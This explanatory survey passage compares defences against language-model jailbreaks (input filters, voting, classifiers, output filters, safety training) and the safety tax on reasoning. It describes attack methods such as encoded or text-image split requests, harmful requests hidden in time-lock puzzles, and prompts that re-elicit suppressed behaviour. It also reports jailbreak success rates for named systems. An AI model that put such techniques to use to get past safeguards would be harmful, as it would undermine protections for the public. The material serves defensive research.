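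A perplexity filter needs only one pass through a small model, and it works against computer-optimised prompts that look like gibberish. It does little against fluent text. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu and colleagues cite an automated search that produces natural-sounding prompts that pass simple perplexity checks. The filter can also reject harmless text that looks odd, such as a list of serial numbers.

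In paraphrasing, a second model restates the prompt, and the main model receives only the new version. This probably stops attacks that depend on exact characters, but probably not requests whose meaning is harmful, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Paraphrasing requires an extra generation per request and spoils tasks where the wording matters, such as proofreading.

### Voting over altered copies

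SmoothLLM also relies on attacks being fragile. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes random characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the user gets one of the answers with the majority label.

Suppose that an attack fails on each altered copy with a probability of 0.8, and that the software makes ten copies. The defence holds if at least six answers are safe:

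P(at least 6 safe) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 10, or about 0.967

With one altered copy, the attack would succeed 20% of the time, and the vote cuts this to 3.3%. Most of the remaining successes come from five–five ties. If the software refused on ties, the attack would succeed only 0.6% of the time.

The vote helps here because most answers were already safe. If an attack fails on only 40% of altered copies, at least six of ten answers will be safe just 17% of the time, so voting is worse than using a single copy. Average failure rates can mislead for the same reason. If half of all attack prompts fail on every altered copy and the other half fail on 60% of copies, the average failure rate is still 80%, but the vote gives a safe answer only 82% of the time.

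### Deleting tokens and checking again

Another method runs a safety classifier on the prompt, deletes some tokens, and runs the classifier again on what is left. It rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any version. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, deleting from zero to 20 tokens from the end produces 21 versions, one of which is the original request. The method therefore catches the padded request whenever the classifier would catch the original, which is a firmer guarantee than most defences offer.

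The guarantee covers only padding of the expected length and position. If the extra tokens could be anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly. There are 161,700 ways to delete three tokens from a 100-token prompt. More checks also produce more false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would reject about 19% of harmless prompts over 21 independent checks. The actual figure would be lower because the versions overlap heavily.

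### Classifiers and added context

An input classifier reads the prompt once and either blocks it or passes it to the main model. Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models fine-tuned for this job. A classifier is quick, but it outputs only a yes or a no, and a prompt that it wrongly passes reaches the main model with no warning.

Some defences add a safety warning to the model's input. The simplest version wraps every request in a fixed reminder to answer safely. Xu and colleagues instead have a separate defender write a report on each request. If the defender judges the request clearly unsafe, the software refuses it. Otherwise, the main model reads the report R followed by the request x. Deliberative alignment trains a model to produce this kind of analysis in its own chain of thought. Because the defender produces it here, the method also works on a main model that the deployer can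 access only through a provider's service.

The defender has two versions. The fast one is a small guard model that outputs a safety label and a list of risk categories in one pass. The slow one is an agent that can break the request into parts, extract names and substances, run further checks on what it finds, and then write a longer report. In tests with five families of jailbreak, both versions reduced attack success rates and toxicity. The agent did better when the prompt's purpose was disguised or scattered through a long text, but it is probably too resource-intensive for a service to run on every request.

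### Optimising the embeddings

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, April 2026) proposed adjusting the embeddings of each prompt's tokens, rather than its words, until the model gives a harmless answer. The method does not change the model's weights.

Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the harm score, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's moderation tool gives to the model's answer. Nobody can compute a gradient through the moderation tool, so the method estimates one by trial:

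g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Each Uᵢ is a random nudge, μ sets its size, and N is the number of nudges. The method then takes a step of fixed length η in the direction opposite to g, which gives X − η g/‖g‖.

For example, the answer to a single embedding (1, 2) might have a harm score of 0.6, with μ set to 0.1. If a nudge in the direction (1, 0) lowers the score to 0.5, it contributes (−1, 0) to the estimate. If a nudge in the direction (0, 1) raises the score to 0.65, it contributes (0, 0.5). The average is (−0.5, 0.25), so a step of length 0.1 in the opposite direction moves the embedding to about (1.09, 1.96). The experiments needed only eight nudges per step, even though real embeddings have over a thousand numbers. The embeddings also moved so little that each one's nearest token was still the original.

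The table shows how many of Llama 3.1-8B's answers the moderation tool flagged. RESTA adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a vote, and AdaSteer adjusts the model's activations.

| Defence | 2,000 disguised harmful prompts | 400 direct harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | 122 | 13 |
| RESTA | 199 | 25 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 22 |
| Optimised embeddings | 0 | 0 |

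The weak results for SmoothLLM and RESTA fit the earlier arithmetic. Most of these prompts are harmful because of their meaning, which small random changes leave intact. The zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the same moderation tool was used to guide the search and to grade the answers. The search continued until the tool's score fell below 0.1 or ten steps had passed. Grading the answers with a different tool would have been a fairer test.

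The method also depends on a model's existing safety training. On Gemma 3, a weaker model with 1 billion parameters, it reduced flagged answers only from 278 to 59. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Llama and requires access to the embeddings, which providers do not usually offer to customers.

### Filtering the answer

An output filter checks the answer instead of the request. It can block a harmful answer or, like the tool MLLM-Protector, pass it to a second model that rewrites it. This helps against disguised requests, because the answer is often openly harmful even when the request was not. The drawback is delay, since the service must either hold text back until the filter has checked it or risk showing the user part of a harmful answer.

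An answer can also be hard for a filter to read, for instance if it is written in code. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore recommends that providers also monitor the model's hidden reasoning and activations. The user has less influence over the form of the reasoning than over the form of the answer.

### The two families side by side

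| | Training and architecture | Input processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | Whoever can change the model | Usually anyone who controls the prompt |
| Extra cost per request | Little or none for most methods | From one quick check to ten or more full answers |
| Updating it | Another training run for each model | A new filter or prompt, often shared by several models |
| Use of the unfolding answer | Possible at every token | None, in most methods |
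| Disguised requests | The model can stop when the answer turns harmful | The defence must detect the purpose in advance |
| After release of the weights | Stays in the copy until someone trains it away | Protects only copies whose users choose to run it |

Optimised embeddings are an exception to this pattern because they need access to the model and use several trial answers. Architectural methods are also exceptions in the compute they need, because a model that backtracks sometimes writes an answer twice.

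The difference in timing probably matters most against jailbreaks. An input classifier makes one decision, before the model writes anything. A model with recovery training can turn away from a harmful answer at any token, and in a model trained with circuit breakers, the activations can disrupt the answer as it is being written.

### Tests on the same attacks

Few studies test both families against the same attacks. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does so with models that read images as well as text. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, does what the user asked and gives a fair amount of detail. The table shows attack success rates on OpenAI's GPT-4o with ten input defences and three output filters.

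| Broad class of attack | No defence | Input: median | Input: best | Output: median | Output: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting images | 23.0% | 11.8% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| Text in images | 9.7% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Encoded requests | 56.6% | 52.5% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.3% |
| Requests split between text and image | 12.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.2% | 3.7% |

The typical input defence did almost nothing against encoded requests, while the typical output filter cut their success rate by about two thirds. One would expect this if the encoding hides the request but the answer still contains the harm. The typical input defence did better against distracting images and split requests.

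No input defence was best against every type of attack. QGuard, a classifier, stopped nearly all the encoded requests but lowered the rate for distracting images only to 18.7%. JailGuard, which compares the model's responses to altered copies of the input, did best on distracting images but had almost no effect on encoded requests. These figures don't cover harmless requests, so a classifier that rejected every unusual-looking input would score very well.

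Jia and colleagues tested training on a different model, LLaVA-1.5. Fine-tuning on safety examples, a method called VLGuard, cut the success rate of attacks using text in images from 15.5% to zero and that of attacks using split requests from 20.2% to 1.2%. These relative reductions, of 100% and 94%, are slightly larger than those of the best input defence in each row (87% and 91%) and much larger than those of the median input defence (13% and 66%).

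This is only modest evidence in favour of training, because the base models differ and only one training method was compared with ten input defences. The other two kinds of attack hardly ever worked on LLaVA-1.5 even without a defence, so they can't be used to measure what training adds. The success rate for encoded requests rose after fine-tuning, from 0.7% to 1.1% in the results table and by slightly more in the paper's text. Jia and colleagues suggest this may be a new weakness, but a change this small could be due to chance.

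### What filters cannot guarantee

Two theoretical results set limits on the two families of defences. For filters, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can tell the prompts that lead to harm from innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. In one kind, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. This takes the solver t squarings in a row, starting from r, and extra computers do not speed it up. Whoever set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

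For example, let r be 2, t be 10 and n be 77. The solver needs ten squarings to find the remainder of 2¹⁰²⁴ after division by 77. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by 6 × 10. The answer is then 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use a value of n so large that nobody can find its prime factors in a reasonable time.

In the proof, an adversary locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve it and the filter does not. To the filter, the prompt looks just like a harmless one. The result rests on three assumptions:

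- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers accept in some form.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary and would itself need aligning.
- The model looks for such puzzles in its prompts, solves them and obeys what it finds. This is a model that the proof constructs, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may seem contrived.

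The last assumption limits the theorem's practical relevance, because the theorem shows that a bad case exists but not that any current model is one. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost victims over $60 million in 2016.

The result also extends to other settings. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the filter fails even when it has much more time. Filters that rewrite prompts, for example by paraphrasing them, fail against a model whose hidden signal survives the rewriting. Another version of the result covers output filters, even those that run longer than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise in the answer itself. A long business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain groups of customers is one example, whereas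 instructions for a weapon are usually easier to spot.

### What training cannot guarantee

The limit on training is older. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove, under certain assumptions, that if training only makes a behaviour rarer, some prompt can still bring it out. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

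P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem states that a prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences

is enough to make the whole model behave about as badly as P₋, to within a margin ε. Here β measures how easily a sentence tells the two components apart, as a KL divergence.

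The length depends on the logarithm of α because a prompt is evidence about which component is generating the text. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences, so three are enough. Training that made the behaviour another million times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

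The same paper also bounds how much added safety context can help. If a developer places a fixed safety prompt before the conversation, the attacker needs a longer prompt, but the required length grows only in proportion to the safety prompt's length. Sampling n answers and keeping the safest adds (ln n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, which is less than half a sentence for 100 answers when β is 10.

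How well the theorem applies to real models depends on whether they resemble the mixture. The theorem requires P₋ to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt and to differ from P₊ by a steady amount at each sentence. A model that has learned to break off harmful answers, or that lacks the relevant knowledge, may have no such component. The theorem also allows prompts of any length, whereas a service can limit their length.

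The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness in Llama 2 13B. They used separately fine-tuned models in place of the components because nobody can extract the real ones. The trained model lost its alignment after about as many sentences as the theory predicted, but this provides little evidence about detailed dangerous knowledge.

| | Ball and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
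| Limits | Filters outside the model | Training that makes a behaviour rarer but leaves it possible |
| Main claim | For some models, no fast filter can detect the harmful prompts | Some prompt brings the behaviour back |
| Needs | Time-lock puzzles, a fast filter and a specially built model | A persistent, distinguishable bad component and no limit on prompt length |
| Leaves open | Whether any real model behaves this way | Whether training can remove the bad component |

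The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions. Ball and colleagues say that judgement has to be part of the model, since filters outside it cannot guarantee safety. Wolf and colleagues say that developers need methods that control the model while it runs, such as steering its activations. Both theorems rule out a guarantee, but a defence may still help, because an attacker who needs a very rare prompt may give up or attract attention before finding it.

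Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider the two limits together. Much safety training reweights answers without ruling any out. In the exact solution for RLHF, for example, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), which is never zero. If a filter with limited computing power then misses some harmful answers, there is always some chance that one gets through.

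They also wrapped several models in filters that could pick among more and more candidate answers. The rate of harmful answers fell at first and then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. This is only weak evidence that the rate has a minimum above zero, because they detected harm largely by keywords, which can flag a refusal that repeats the user's words. The rate might also have fallen further with more candidates.

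### Layers in current systems

In practice, each family's limits matter less than how well both withstand a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeat most published defences of both families. Large providers now combine several kinds of defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups these into limits on capability, training for safe behaviour, detection and intervention, and control over who gets access.

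Timm and colleagues tested flagship models from four providers in July 2026. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the two strongest systems at over $14,000, if one exists.

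| System | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert design | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing systems than as actual prices. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, so the true counts are probably higher. More importantly, the test left out attacks that adapt to the system's replies. A score of zero therefore shows resistance to known techniques, and Timm and colleagues describe their standard as a minimum.

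They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar progress in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). Testers eventually broke every system they tried, but for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, which is consistent with the layers around closed models contributing a lot to their defence. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation between models.

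### One attempt and fifty

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes more recent figures from its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a system's safeguards. In December 2026, it listed these rates for three models released the month before.

| System | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
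| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

For Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%, the same calculation gives 95%. Independence is again only a rough assumption, since fifty versions of one flawed idea may all fail for the same reason. A provider may also notice the pattern and close the account.

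In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, success seemed to depend on the attacker as well as the system. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, almost anyone who made 1,260 would have broken a model at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some participants surely made far fewer attempts than the average, but skill probably explains part of the gap too. Success rates also varied widely by system, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

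### Which layer gets the credit?

Timm and colleagues sent their attacks through the providers' services, where filters usually surround the model, and scored the text that came back. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter both count as a failed attack, so none of these rates measures safety training alone. Suppose a model alone answers 20% of attacks and a filter misses 7% of those answers. The combined success rate is 1.4%, the same as for an unfiltered model that answers 1.4% of attacks. If someone stole or released the weights, the first model could be run without its filter, and the same attacks would succeed 20% of the time on it but still 1.4% of the time on the second.

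To measure each layer's effect separately, a tester would need to run the same weights with and without the other safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 come close to such a pair. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes them, like the 5.1 versions, as one model under different safeguards. Any difference in their results on the same attacks would come mainly from the safeguards around the model.

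Anthropic does not appear to think its safety training is enough on its own. On 30 November 2026, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of newer frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

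## Does safety training make a model less capable?

Safety training changes the same weights a model uses for mathematics and programming, so it could make the model worse at both. Researchers call such a loss the alignment tax or, for safety training specifically, the safety tax. A filter avoids this loss because it doesn't change the weights. Over-refusal is a different problem, in which the model could do the task but refuses.

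### How training could lower ability

Training a model to refuse can weaken other skills that depend on the same weights. Suppose mathematics works best when a weight w is 1 and refusals work best when it is 2, with losses of (w − 1)² and (w − 2)². Training on refusals alone moves w to 2 and raises the mathematics loss from 0 to 1. Training on both equally moves w to 1.5, where each loss is 0.25. A real model has billions of weights, and some settings of them often suit both skills, but training on refusals alone does not push the model towards those settings.

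Training on short refusals can also shorten a model's reasoning. A reasoning model may need thousands of tokens to solve a hard problem. If every safety example contains two sentences of reasoning followed by an answer, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to stop reasoning early, and this may carry over to mathematics.

Models also learn faults in their training data. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. They suspected this was partly because they had instructed contractors to reward humility.

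### The alignment tax in 2022

After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing sensible continuations of a passage (HellaSwag), and on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large tax would encourage people to use unaligned models. They reduced it by mixing in updates on pretraining text, which adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

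maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref) + γ E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets the weight on predicting such text well. In the one-weight example, this term would pull w back towards 1. Adding the term improved scores on all the affected tests, and contractors liked the answers just as much. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

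InstructGPT had no refusal training, so this tax was a cost of fine-tuning in general.

Model size also mattered. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published the same year, Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered the scores of its smaller models but maintained or raised those of its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) studied the problem in a model with 3 billion parameters. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the best remedy in that study was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after training, though a slight loss remained.

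### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model. All three started from the same ordinary Qwen model and learned to reason from different data. The researchers fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests, paired with one of two kinds of answer. In DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, each answer is a short, fixed passage of thinking followed immediately by a refusal. The answers in SafeChain contain long chains of thought written by a larger DeepSeek model.

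The table shows the results for s1.1. The last column gives the share of 1,000 unseen harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1 | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
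| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left s1.1 worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from. SafeChain harmed reasoning less, but the resulting model was less safe than the one trained with DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effect on competition mathematics is uncertain because the 10-point drop amounts to only three problems on a 30-problem test.

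For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only the science test.

| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GPQA | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | GPQA | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| LIMO | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but the LIMO result doesn't fit that conclusion well. After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points on the science test and gave slightly more harmful answers, so it cannot have traded capability for safety. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain, whose answers came from a related model. Huang and colleagues suspected that training data reduces a model's capability less when it resembles the model's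 own output.

### Is the loss due to safety or to the form of the answers?

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion by changing the wording of the safety data while keeping its content. They had the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model rephrase the thinking and refusals in three datasets, then trained it on either the original or the rephrased version. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

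| Dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

R1-ACT provides the clearest evidence that a large part of the capability loss came from the form of the training answers. The original and rewritten answers made the model equally safe, but the rewritten ones left it with twice the reasoning score. Even with the rewritten answers, its scores were 9 to 16 points below the starting level.

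In one experiment, gentler training removed the remaining loss of reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of add-on weights on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, at a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Safe answers rose to 98.7%, and the reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above its starting value. The original wording had no effect on safety in this setting, which is odd and makes the two versions hard to compare. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can become much safer without a measurable loss of reasoning.

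The way a model trains on its answers matters too. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using requests from SafeChain for all three. Two of the methods train the model to imitate existing answers, written either by another model or by the model itself under instructions to refuse harmful requests.

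OPSA corrects the model's answers as it generates them. A frozen copy of the model receives the same request, plus an instruction that encourages it to refuse harmful requests and help with others. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's. Almost nothing changes where the two already agree, so most of the correction falls on the early tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

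| Training | Harmful answers, average | Reasoning, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 68.3% |
| Imitating another model's answers | 41.3% | 63.8% |
| Imitating its own earlier answers | 17.2% | 64.8% |
| Correcting its answers as it writes (OPSA) | 12.5% | 67.9% |

The safest models here lost the least ability, the opposite of what we would expect if safety itself reduced ability. However, all five models did worse on both mathematics tests after OPSA. The smallest lost about 7 points on one and 12 on the other, while the rest lost at most 4. Gains in programming more than offset these losses for two models, but the other three finished below their starting averages.

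### Training on reasoned safe answers

A month after *Safety Tax*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in *RealSafe-R1* that they had made DeepSeek's models safer without compromising their reasoning. They had noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often mentioned the risks of a harmful request in its chain of thought and then complied anyway. They first gave it written safety policies, as in deliberative alignment, but it sometimes reasoned that a request belonged in a less restrictive category. They then told it to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, and kept 15,000 of the resulting refusals, a third of them in reply to jailbreaks.

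They fine-tuned five smaller models on these examples. DeepSeek had already trained those models on R1's reasoning, so the new answers resembled their usual output. In the table, the reasoning score is the average across two mathematics tests, GPQA and a programming test. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is measured using jailbreaks that another model refines.

| Parameters | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Programming before | Programming after | Harm before | Harm after |
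|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 40.8% | 38.8% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 7 billion | 59.5% | 58.5% | 34.3% | 30.7% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 8 billion | 55.4% | 54.6% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 68.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% | 50.0% | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 32 billion | 71.0% | 69.9% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Safety training probably made Zhang and colleagues' models slightly less capable, since programming scores fell at every model size. Most of this loss doesn't show in the reported averages because they include TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, on which scores rose by 3 to 8 points. The models also refused far more harmless requests.

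Reasoned answers may not fully explain why the loss of capability was small. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch, while Huang and colleagues trained for five at a learning rate ten times as high.

*STAIR* starts with ordinary models and teaches them to reason about safety. The model explores many chains of reasoning for each request, and rates its own final answers for helpfulness H and safety S, both between −1 and 1. The reward is

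R = S·H + 2S

which equals S(H + 2). Since H + 2 is always positive, every safe answer beats every unsafe one. Among safe answers, more help earns more. A bare refusal with S at 1 and H at −0.5 gets 1.5, and a safe, useful answer with H at 0.8 gets 2.8. For unsafe answers the effect of H is reversed, so detailed instructions for a crime score lower than vague ones. Three rounds of DPO then teach the model to prefer the better reasoning steps.

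| Llama-3.1-8B | Resistance to jailbreaks (0 to 1) | School mathematics | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 85.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.47 | 72.0% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 84.2% | 15.3% |
| *STAIR* | 0.88 | 87.6% | 38.7% |

On a Qwen model, *STAIR* lowered the mathematics score slightly, from 87.5% to 85.8%. Half of the data for ordinary SFT and DPO was general requests with helpful answers, so refusals alone are unlikely to explain why ordinary SFT lowered Llama's mathematics score by 14 points. The SFT answers were in a plain conversational style without step-by-step reasoning, so their form may again be part of the reason. But *STAIR* also trains the model to reason, which could raise scores enough to hide a loss from safety training.

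### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, tried to prevent the loss through the design of the reward. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each answer's advantage is

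Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all the answers are equally unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. When each answer is safe with a probability of 0.05, a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers only about 34% of the time (1 − 0.05⁸ − 0.95⁸). Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, therefore also fine-tunes the model on a safe example answer to each harmful prompt.

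Beacon's reward depends on the kind of prompt. A reward model gives each answer a score for safety, r_s, and others for usefulness and honesty. With r̄ as the mean of all three, the rule is

- harmful prompt: R = F · r_s
- harmless prompt: R = F · min(r_s, r̄)

F is 1 if the answer has the right format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model refuses a harmless request and scores 0.95 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.6 for honesty. The mean of the three is 0.55, which is lower than the safety score, so the reward is 0.55. A helpful answer that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. If only safety counted, the refusal would get the higher reward, 0.95 against 0.9. Taking the minimum also prevents a high usefulness score from making up for a low safety score, because an answer that scores 0.3 for safety can never earn more than 0.3.

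Beacon also adds a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, but only on harmless prompts. Penalizing drift on harmful prompts would counteract the changes that safety training is meant to make.

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning, ordinary GRPO | Reasoning, Beacon | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers, Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 75.7% | 78.0% | 29.8% | 1.9% |
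| Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | 78.1% | 80.6% | 26.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 69.2% | 67.5% | 70.5% | 57.9% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67.7% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 8.2% |

The comparison with ordinary GRPO is good evidence that Beacon preserves reasoning better. The reward rule and the selective penalty explain only part of this advantage. When Chen and colleagues added them to the rest of the method, Qwen3-8B's reasoning score rose by 1.8 points.

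It is less clear that Beacon improves a model's reasoning. Most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from GPQA, where it rose from 50.7% to 61.3%, and school mathematics, where it rose from 85.3% to 92.8%. Fu and colleagues scored the original Qwen3-8B at 58.8% and 95.5% on those two tests, so Chen and colleagues' testing method may have understated its starting ability. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even DirectRefusal raised the GPQA score, to 59.4%.

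DirectRefusal harmed reasoning much less here than in *Safety Tax*. The four models' average reasoning scores changed by between −4.7 and +1.9 points, whereas s1.1's fell by 31 points in *Safety Tax*. The loss therefore depends on the model and the training settings as well as the data.

### The cost of steering

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for a trade-off between alignment and helpfulness. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, for example one that points from harmful towards harmless answers. The steering strength r is the vector's length. They measure alignment B as the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness as the probability P of the correct answer to an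 unrelated question.

If the vector separates good answers from bad ones, then

B ≥ tanh(ar + artanh B₀)

where B₀ is the alignment without steering and a measures how well the vector separates the answers. The curve rises in an almost straight line at first and levels off near 1.

On an unrelated question, the vector favours neither right nor wrong answers. It nudges their scores at random, some up and some down. A nudge of size z multiplies an answer's weight by e^z or e^(−z), and the average of the two is about 1 + z²/2. Small nudges therefore almost cancel out, but what remains grows with the square of the strength. In simplified form, the result is

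P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + b²r²/2)]

where P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering and b measures the size of the nudges. The full version has further constants that loosen the bound, and it holds with high probability, not with certainty. The table uses a = b = 0.5, B₀ = 0 and P₀ = 0.8.

| Steering strength | Alignment, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
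| 1 | 0.46 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 57% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 31% |

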